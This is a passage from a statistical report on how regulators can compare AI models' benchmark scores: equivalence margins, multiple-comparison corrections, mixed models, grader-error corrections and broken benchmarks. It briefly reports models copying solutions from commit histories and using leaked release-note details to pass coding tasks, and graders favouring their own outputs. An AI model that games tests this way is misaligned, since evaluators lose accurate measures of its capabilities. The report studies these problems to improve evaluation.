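The second set was the ten highest-scoring models on a public MMLU-Pro leaderboard. Four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking were unresolved despite the benchmark's 12,032 questions, and six were unresolved when Kotawala clustered the questions by subject.

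To check the method, Kotawala calculated the required number of items for three of the 40 pairs and drew 1,000 random samples of that size for each pair. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples, close to the intended 80%.

An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant, because Kotawala's criterion requires a gap of at least 2.80 standard errors, while significance requires only 1.96. The criterion also depends on the observed gap, which is a poor guide to the true gap when the models are close. For three of the seven closest pairs, the uncertainty was large enough that the benchmark might have had enough items after all.

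A regulator can avoid this circularity by using the margin in place of the observed gap. For a 3-point margin and a 15% disagreement rate, the benchmark needs about 1,300 independent items, whatever gap the provider reports. GPQA-diamond and HumanEval fall far short of that with a single run per item.

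## Comparisons across many benchmarks and many models

The Code's "similarly safe" condition covers all the relevant benchmarks at once, and the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with several advanced models. When a decision combines many tests, its false positive rate can be much higher than that of each test alone if one significant result is enough for a verdict, or much lower if every result must be significant.

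### "Worse on any" and "no worse on all"

Suppose a regulator tests a candidate model on ten independent benchmarks and declares it more dangerous than the reference model if it scores significantly higher on any of them at the 5% level. If the two models are equal, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. For ten tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/10 = 0.005. *Holm's method* is slightly more powerful. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less.

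A looser standard is the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false positives among the differences an evaluator declares. To keep it at 5% across ten comparisons, the Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the smallest p-value with 0.005, the second smallest with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on, and accepts every difference up to the last one that meets its threshold. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.008, 0.012 and seven values above 0.2, Bonferroni and Holm each find one difference and Benjamini–Hochberg finds three.

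A regulator that would fine a provider over a single result above the limit should use Holm's method, because one false positive would mean fining an innocent company. When the tests only serve as warnings, correcting for multiple comparisons can do harm. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, calls such correction counterproductive for drug safety tests that flag a potential risk, because a stricter threshold makes real risks easier to miss. Controlling the false discovery rate is a reasonable compromise for deciding which of many warnings to investigate.

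The evaluator also has to decide which tests to include in the correction for multiple comparisons. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied Benjamini–Hochberg to its main tests, labelled the others exploratory and reported their p-values uncorrected. This approach is sound if the evaluator chooses the main tests before seeing the results.

A provider claiming similar safety has to show, on each of the ten benchmarks, that the candidate is not worse by more than the margin. These tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, for the same reason as the two one-sided tests of equivalence. A candidate that is worse by more than the margin on one benchmark can qualify only by falsely passing that benchmark's test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*, and *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical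 trials* confirms that it requires no adjustment of the significance level.

Requiring a significant effect on more than one measure reduces statistical power. Drug regulators have this requirement for some disorders, including migraine and Alzheimer's disease. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* notes that with two independent measures, each tested with 80% power, a trial has a 64% chance of succeeding on both.

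### Ten benchmarks and an identical model

Requiring all scores to be "lower than or equal to" the reference's severely reduces power. Ignoring ties, an exact copy of the reference has a 50% chance of meeting this rule on each benchmark, so its chance of meeting it on all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If a margin lets the copy pass each benchmark 95% of the time, it passes all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

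| Benchmarks | Copy passes all, no margin | Copy passes all, 95% chance on each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 25% | 90% |
| 5 | 3% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 36% |

Read literally, the rule would therefore disqualify almost every model that is exactly as safe as its reference. It would also give providers an incentive to run as few benchmarks as possible. A margin weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, so the AI Office should specify the benchmarks for each risk.

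Independence is a realistic assumption for an exact copy, because its scores differ from the reference's only through chance variation between runs. Real candidates differ from their references in ways that affect many benchmarks together. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that benchmarks are more closely related than current reporting practice implies. If a candidate is as likely to be ahead of the reference as behind it on each of ten benchmarks, but the differences on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, its chance of scoring no higher on any of them is 1 in 11. Most of the candidates that pass are then somewhat weaker overall, which is the intended result of the rule.

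A provider can recover the lost power by using more items. In the earlier example with a 3-point margin, an equal model needed about 1,400 items for an 80% chance of passing one benchmark. For an 80% chance of passing all ten, it needs a 97.8% chance on each (0.978¹⁰ ≈ 0.80), which takes about 3,000 items per benchmark. Specialised tests of dangerous capabilities are rarely that large.

Averaging the ten differences would take far fewer items, but a 20-point jump on a virology benchmark would raise the average by only 2 points if nothing else changed. It would be better to require a few large benchmarks for each risk and apply the margin to each benchmark.

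### Several reference models

The same logic applies when there are several references. If the regulator names three models as the most advanced and a provider must show that its candidate falls short of each one, no correction is necessary. *Improved Efficiency for Cross-Arm Comparisons via Platform Designs* (2021) tests whether a treatment is non-inferior to the best of several others by requiring it to pass against each of them, so the evaluator does not have to establish which one is best.

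A provider that may choose which of its earlier models to use as the reference has more chances to pass. If it compares the candidate with five references and needs to show similarity to only one, a candidate whose true difference from each is exactly at the margin could have up to a 25% chance of a false pass. The provider should name one reference in advance or correct for the number of references it tried.

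### Mixed models, step by step

Separate tests use each benchmark's results in isolation. A *mixed model* is a statistical model that analyses them together. For items marked right or wrong, a simple version is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = μ + αₘ + *u*ᵢ

where *p* is the chance that AI model *m* gets item *i* right.

1. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It has no upper or lower limit, so adding effects together can't produce a chance above 100%.
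2. μ is the overall level of success.
3. αₘ is the ability of AI model *m*. It is a *fixed effect*, because the evaluator wants to know its value for these particular models.
4. *u*ᵢ is the easiness of item *i*. It is a *random effect*, because the items stand for a wider population. The mixed model assumes that easiness follows a bell curve around zero and estimates how wide that curve is.
5. Software finds the values that make the observed results most probable. The comparison is the candidate's α minus the reference's.

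If that difference is 0.5, the candidate's odds of success on every item are e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times the reference's. On a hard item where the reference succeeds 12% of the time, the candidate succeeds 18% of the time.

Evaluators can add terms for groups of items, benchmarks or prompts. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) had language models answer yes-or-no questions about 200 papers. It treated the AI models and questions as fixed effects and the papers as random effects. It then compared each model with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview using *Dunnett's test*, which corrects only for comparisons with a single reference and so loses less power than correcting for every pair. The study found no significant difference from Gemini for four models, but without an equivalence margin, this does not establish that they are equivalent to it.

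### What NIST gained

The NIST study of 22 AI models applied mixed-effects models to results from GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). NIST reports that the mixed-effects estimates of generalised accuracy were close to plain averages. On GPQA-Diamond, the usual formula gave the widest confidence intervals, averaging repeated runs of each item gave narrower ones, and the mixed-effects model gave the narrowest.

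The mixed model also estimated how difficult each question was. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the estimated difficulty of a question was only weakly related to the level its writers had assigned. Such estimates can help an evaluator find faulty questions.

Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between runs. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about judging logical arguments. Repeated runs of the same question gave more consistent results on the table task than on the logic task, but results varied more from question to question. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend relatively more of it on new questions for the table task and on repeated runs for the logic task.

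The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple equation above assumes that item easiness follows a bell curve and that a model's advantage is the same on every item, apart from chance. A candidate fine-tuned on virology would violate the second assumption if it had an advantage only on virology items. Keller and colleagues tested the approach on both simulated data and real results. NIST claims similar estimates and greater precision for mixed models that are "well specified". Evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data.

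### Six models and 1,497 questions

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends paired tests to any number of models. This August preprint by an independent researcher applies a mixed model to the scores themselves instead of the log-odds:

score = μ + αₘ + subject effect + question effect + remaining noise

The subject and question effects are random. With two models and no groups, the method gives the same result as Miller's paired test.

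In a simulation with four equally accurate models and 400 shared questions, testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false positive 19% of the time. The formula for independent tests gives 26%, but the pairs share models, so their false positives tend to occur together. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4%.

Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open-weight models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions from 14 subjects. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly in uncorrected paired tests, and three did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. In the mixed model with Bonferroni correction, only two of those three remained significant. The third pair's p-value was 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which the preprint did not use, would have kept all five pairs significant in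 the paired tests.

An analyst can also easily misspecify the mixed model. Mandujano Reyes first included a random effect for the subject but none for the question, which discarded most of the benefit of pairing. The standard error of each difference was 1.57 points, compared with 1.30 in the corrected version.

Even the corrected version uses the same standard error, 1.30, for every pair. In the paired tests, the standard error for Yi-6B and its chat version was 1.13, presumably because two versions of one model agree on more questions than unrelated models do. A provider's candidate and reference will often be this closely related, and a direct paired test would then be more precise.

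### Partial pooling and HiBayES

If a benchmark has few items, a mixed model can use results from other benchmarks to steady the estimate. This is *partial pooling*. The estimate for each benchmark moves towards the average of all benchmarks, and it moves further when the benchmark's own data are noisy. The weight on the benchmark's own result is

τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true differences across benchmarks and SE is the standard error on this one.

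Suppose the candidate is 1 point ahead on average and τ is 3 points. On a large benchmark, the candidate is 5 points ahead with a standard error of 1, so the weight is 0.9 and the estimate moves only from 5 to 4.6. On a small virology benchmark, the candidate is 12 points ahead with a standard error of 8, so the weight is 0.12 and the estimate falls from 12 to 2.4.

Pooling usually makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide the one large increase that a regulator is looking for. In this example, the upper bound on virology is still 7.0 points, so the candidate fails a 3-point margin. If the provider added many benchmarks on which the two models hardly differ, bringing the average to 0 and τ to 1, the same virology result would give an estimate of 0.2 and an upper bound of 1.8, and the candidate would pass. A regulator should therefore not let harmless benchmarks influence the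 estimate for a dangerous capability.

The UK AI Security Institute's software for this kind of analysis uses *hierarchical* models, with levels such as runs within items, items within benchmarks, and benchmarks within domains. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *HiBayES*. It is Bayesian, so it needs a prior for each unknown quantity. They recommend it especially for tests with fewer than 20 results, because agent tasks can cost hundreds of dollars each.

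Luettgau and colleagues' main examples have far more data than that, and there their method makes little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items. Their 95% interval for that score is 44% to 49%, nearly the same as the ordinary 95% interval of 44% to 50%. They warn that the ordinary standard error is much narrower than their interval, but one standard error to each side covers only about half the width of any ordinary 95% interval.

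On most of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, models either succeeded in all ten attempts or failed in all ten. A hierarchical statistical model that gave each task its own success probability predicted the data better than one that did not, a check that comparing averages doesn't provide.

Luettgau and colleagues also claim that their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates everything in one model. Partial pooling does reduce false positives by pulling extreme results towards the average, but the size of the reduction depends on the priors and the data. The method doesn't guarantee a 5% limit on false positives, so a regulator that needs one should ask for simulations that estimate the false positive rate.

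Their rule for equivalence is unsuitable for regulation. Under it, two models count as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose the reference scores 70% on 2,000 items and the candidate scores 80% on 20. The candidate's interval, roughly 60% to 90%, contains the reference's, so the two count as equivalent despite the 10-point gap. As with "no significant difference", a smaller test is easier to pass, and the remedy is again to set a margin.

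### "Among the most advanced" is a claim about rank

A model's rank depends on its own score and on the scores of the other models. When several models have similar true scores, small measurement errors can change their order. An evaluator can express this uncertainty as a *rank interval*, built from tests of every pair of models. If rank 1 is the best, a model's best rank in the interval is one plus the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it.

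The next table applies this to the six models that Mandujano Reyes compared, using the three differences that remained after Holm's correction.

| Model | Accuracy | Significantly better models | Significantly worse models | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 29.1% | 0 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.8% | 0 | 1 | 1 to 5 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 27.1% | 0 | 0 | 1 to 6 |
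| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 25.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Yi-6B | 25.3% | 1 | 0 | 2 to 6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.8% | 2 | 0 | 3 to 6 |

Any of the six models could be among the three best. If "most advanced" meant the top three, neither a provider nor a regulator could prove whether a given model was in the group, so whoever had the burden of proof would lose every case.

The rank intervals also depend on what the benchmark is meant to represent. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When the analysis treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had a single clear rank. When it treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. Requiring a difference of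 more than 2 points made the intervals overlap in both analyses. Article 51 concerns capabilities in general, which favours the analysis that treats subjects as a sample.

The 15 models were almost indistinguishable on virology, one of 27 subjects that Neuhof and Benjamini classified as uninformative. A high overall rank is therefore poor evidence about a model's virology-related danger.

Evaluators should also be careful when using the bootstrap to estimate ranks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) reports simulations in which bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when some models were tied, compared with 98% for intervals based on corrected pairwise tests.

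Rank has another weakness as a legal criterion. If a company releases five slightly different versions of a leading model, every model below them drops five places without becoming less capable. The Commission could avoid this by defining the most advanced models as those within a stated distance of the best score.

### Methods that a court can check

An auditor who has both models' results on each item can repeat a paired test in a spreadsheet by counting the disagreements, calculating the standard error and applying Holm's correction if necessary. The test leaves few choices for a provider to exploit, and a judge can follow each step.

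The analyst must choose a hierarchical model's levels, random effects and, in a Bayesian analysis, priors. For HiBayES, the analyst must also confirm that the software's random sampling has settled on a stable answer. A court would be unlikely to notice Mandujano Reyes's missing question effect, which was one line in a formula.

The case for mixed models is strongest when benchmarks differ greatly in size, the data are grouped in several ways, or expensive tasks have only a few runs. A simple test may then have to discard information or ignore the grouping. Bayesian results can also be easier to explain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses conventional methods in its own software but acknowledges that Bayesian probabilities are closer to what people already think a confidence interval means.

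When every AI model answers the same questions, a mixed model may offer little advantage over a simple paired test. In Mandujano Reyes's data, the correct mixed model gave a standard error of 1.30 points, and the paired test for the top and bottom models gave 1.28. The paired test should therefore be the default for comparing a candidate with its reference. A provider that prefers a mixed model should specify the formula in its plan and submit the code and item-level results.

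For an exemption, the AI Office could require the candidate to pass both analyses. The chance of a false acceptance is then at most 5% if at least one analysis is valid, but more of the safe models would fail.

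## Correcting for mistakes by graders and answer keys

The statistical tests described so far assume that every score is correct. Automated graders, usually other language models, score most open-ended responses, and most of the rest are scored using answer keys or software tests. All three methods produce errors, and adding more test items does not remove the resulting bias.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan–Gladen correction

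A grader's *sensitivity*, *q*₁, is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Its *specificity*, *q*₀, is the share of harmless responses that it clears. If θ is a model's true harm rate, the share of its responses that the grader flags is

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

The first term is the harmful responses that the grader catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, first published in 1978 and long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

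θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful responses and clears 95% of harmless ones.

| | Candidate | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Observed harm rate | 8% | 6% |
| Harmful responses flagged, per 1,000 | 32 | 11 |
| Harmless responses flagged, per 1,000 | 48 | 49 |
| True harm rate | 3.5% | 1.2% |

The ratio between the two models rises from 1.3 to 3 after correction, because nearly 50 of each model's flags were false alarms. On AILuminate's scale, this would move the candidate's grade from "good" to the border between "fair" and "poor".

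The difference changes less, from 2 points to 2.4. If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, the correction divides the difference by *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1, a quantity called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that flags at random, and 0.85 here. A poor grader therefore makes two models look more alike, which helps a provider claim similar safety. The margin should apply to the corrected difference.

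If the observed rate is below the false alarm rate, here 5%, the correction gives a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, and set negative estimates to zero. A negative estimate can be due to chance, but it may also mean the specificity is wrong for the responses being graded.

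### When the grader's errors differ between the models

Suppose the grader correctly labels 97% of the candidate's harmless responses as harmless, instead of 95%, and nothing else changes. The candidate's observed harm rate falls from 8% to 6.1%, almost the same as the reference's 6%. Correcting both models with the reference's error rates gives 1.3% and 1.2%, which hides a threefold difference in harm.

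Graders may make mistakes because they favour their own responses, but this bias is hard to measure because those responses may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the grader's scores for its own responses with more trustworthy judgments of the same responses. A weak grader may also pick its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard. To account for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures how much more often the grader picks its own wrong answers than those of an equally capable model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) raises the same concern about graders favouring other models from their own family.

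Labels saying who produced a response can bias a model's grading of it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models grade selections instead of written text, so that style couldn't reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the graders did not know whose selection they were scoring. For selections of equal quality, labelling one as the grader's own raised its score and labelling one as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. Evaluators should therefore hide from graders which model wrote a response, although its style may still reveal this.

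Errors can be unequal for reasons other than favouritism. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The next table gives the results with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
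|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made an already wrong result worse. Dividing by a small Youden's *J* magnifies any mismatch, and *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma 4 31B also underrated Gemma 3 when grading it, although both models belong to the same family.

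Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. If the values clearly differ, the models should not share a correction, but a shared correction may still give a wrong result when there is no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

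Under the Code of Practice, the candidate and the reference will often come from the same provider, so some of the grader's favouritism may cancel out. That is much less likely when a provider contests the presumption of high-impact capabilities by comparing its model with another company's.

### The correction's own uncertainty

Evaluators estimate a grader's error rates from a limited set of human labels, and the confidence interval has to allow for this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the standard error

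SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

Here *n* is the number of automatically graded responses, *m*₀ the number that people labelled harmless and *m*₁ the number they labelled harmful. The three terms under the root are the uncertainty in the observed rate, the specificity and the sensitivity.

The candidate's estimated harm rate is 3.5%, with a standard error of 1.3 points, based on 10,000 graded responses from the candidate and a labelled set of 400 harmless and 100 harmful responses. The 95% interval runs from 1.0% to 6.0%. If the evaluator treated the grader's error rates as known, it would run from 2.9% to 4.2%. Almost all of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the grader's specificity, because most responses are harmless and a small error in the false alarm rate affects them all.

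Lee and colleagues tested their interval, which also includes small-sample adjustments, in simulations with 1,000 graded responses and 200 labels. It contained the true value about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few true values where the two kinds of error canceled each other out.

When models are compared, the width of the interval depends on whether they share a set of labels. If they do, most of the uncertainty about the false alarm rate cancels, and the difference of 2.4 points has an interval from 1.5 to 3.2. With a separate set of 500 labels for each model, the interval runs from −1.2 to 5.9. The shared set is much more precise, but its result is wrong if the grader's errors differ between the models. Even with a shared set, the ratio remains uncertain, because it would be 2 if the grader's true specificity were 96% and 5 if it were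 94.5%, and 400 labels are too few to rule out either value.

When items are paired or grouped, the bootstrap is easier than a formula. The evaluator resamples the labelled and the graded responses separately and repeats the whole correction each time.

A regulator may also want to know whether one model's harm rate is below a fixed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the rate at which the grader would flag responses from a model exactly at that limit, then subtracts a guard band for both kinds of uncertainty. In the example, a true limit of 3% corresponds to a flag rate of 7.55%. With the same numbers of labels and a 5% error rate, the guard band is 1.8 points, so a model passes only if the grader flags less than about 5.75% of its responses. The reference model would narrowly fail because the grader flags 6% of its responses, although its estimated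 harm rate is only 1.2%.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines a few human labels with many automatic grades without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the model's responses, and the evaluator measures the difference between the automatic and human rates on that sample. If the grader flags 8.2% of the labelled responses and people find 3.8% harmful, the grader's rate is 4.4 points too high. Subtracting 4.4 points from its 8% rate on the remaining responses gives an estimate of 3.6%.

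A refinement, PPI++, controls how much the automatic grades count:

estimate = human rate on labelled responses + λ × (automatic rate on unlabelled responses − automatic rate on labelled responses)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely the grader agrees with people. The next table compares the methods for a model with a true harm rate of 3.5%, with 500 randomly chosen responses labeled by people and 10,000 others graded only automatically. The results are calculated using the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

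| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.2 points |
| PPI | 1.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 0.8 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ (0.37) | 0.7 points |

The first two methods are less precise than using only the human labels, because harm is rare and most flags are false alarms. By the criterion in Lee and colleagues, if automatic grades are unlimited and sensitivity equals specificity, both would have to be about 97% for Rogan–Gladen to be more precise than human labels alone at this harm rate. At a harm rate of 50%, about 85% would be enough.

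PPI++ is therefore the better default, but it needs labels from the model under test. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the labels come from an older set with a different share of harmful responses, because PPI is then biased. Rogan–Gladen stays accurate in large samples if the grader's error rates are unchanged.

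Automatic grades can replace few human labels when the judgment is subjective. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. If its errors were equally common in both directions and the two chatbots were evenly matched, even unlimited grades of that quality would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 13%.

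### How many human labels, and which ones

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval 10 points wide, which is too wide for a 3-point margin. The next table estimates how many labels per model an equally safe candidate needs for an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test at the 5% level. It assumes independent responses, unlimited automatic grades, and a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for both models.

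| True rate in both models | Margin | Human labels alone | With PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 3 points | 460 | 310 |
| 50% | 3 points | 3,400 | 950 |
| 3.5% | 1 point | 4,200 | 2,800 |

A regulator should therefore expect to need between 300 and 1,000 labels per model for a 3-point margin, and nine times as many for a 1-point margin. Labelling both models' responses to the same items can reduce the number needed, because the evaluator can then use the paired difference.

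The simplest design is a random sample of each model's responses. For rare harms, sampling flagged and cleared responses separately is more efficient. If the grader flags 800 of the candidate's 10,000 responses, people could label 250 of those and 250 of the 9,200 it cleared. The harm rate is then 8% times the harmful share of the flagged sample plus 92% times the harmful share of the cleared sample. This cuts the standard error from 0.7 to about 0.45 points with the same 500 labels. Labelling only flagged responses would miss every harmful response that the grader cleared. Even if people found no harm in the 250 cleared responses, the harm rate among all cleared responses could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three.

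Labelers should not know which model wrote a response or what grade the grader gave it. They will disagree, so the plan needs a rule for settling disagreements. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of PPI no longer apply if evaluators choose what to label next based on earlier results.

### Broken tests and wrong answers

Software tests and answer keys look more objective than a language model's judgment, but audits in 2026 found serious faults in three prominent benchmarks.

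SWE-bench Verified, one of the six benchmarks in the basket that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any fault they reported. The audit found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

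- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task did not mention. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so correct solutions that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One task described a single fault, while its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

This amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions.

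OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers named tests that let incomplete solutions pass as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

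The top-scoring model on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original solutions.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and checked by experts. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a second version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

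### When the errors cancel

A broken item that both models fail shrinks the gap between their scores without changing their order. A crash marked wrong for both models has the same effect. If 30% of the items are impossible, a true difference of 5 points becomes 3.5.

Errors in an answer key can lower a stronger model's score more than a weaker model's. Suppose two models score 95% and 90% on items with correct keys, and a tenth of the items have wrong keys. If the errors are natural mistakes to make, the weaker model may match the wrong key, and get credit for it, on 40% of those items, and the stronger model on only 5%. Their overall scores would then be 85% and 86%, so the gap between them shrinks from five points to one.

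Other faults favour models that have extra information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task did not state. That information came from the software's later release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

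An audit can introduce its own bias if it checks only one model's failures. Suppose the candidate and the reference each solve 400 of 500 items and fail 40 of the 50 broken ones. An auditor who checks only the reference's failures will remove 40 items. If the candidate passed ten of those, the reference will now score 87.0% and the candidate 84.8%.

The auditor should instead start with the items on which the two models disagree, since only those affect the difference in their scores. The auditor should not know which model passed each item. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, the candidate alone solved 90 and the reference alone solved 60. If lax tests had wrongly passed 30 of the candidate's 90, correcting them would erase its 3-point lead. Checking those 150 items takes much less work than checking all 1,000, though it doesn't show how many impossible items are shrinking the gap.

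After a correction, the evaluator has to rescore both models, so that repairs such as Epoch's do not count as a gain in capability.

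## Differences caused by the test conditions

Even when every grade is correct, a score depends on the software, time limits and instructions the evaluator used to run the model. If these suit the reference better than the candidate, the measured difference *d* is too low, and adding items makes a wrong verdict more likely. Suppose the candidate is truly 5 points more dangerous, the margin is 3 points, and unequal conditions lower the candidate's score by 4 points. The measured difference is then 1 point on average. With the earlier standard error of 2.0 points on 500 items, this candidate wrongly passes the non-inferiority test 26% of the time. It passes 64% of the time with 2,000 items and 99% of the time with 8,000.

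### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published GPT-6 Astra's scores with two harnesses on the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

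| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. With both models on the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which cuts Astra's lead from 92 percentage points to 55.

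OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

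Other models also gain from tailored harnesses. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level in a tailored harness built by Nvidia. Clearing every level doesn't guarantee a perfect score, because the ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how few actions a model needs. But most of Astra's 32-point lead over Opus 5 might disappear if each model ran in a harness built for it.

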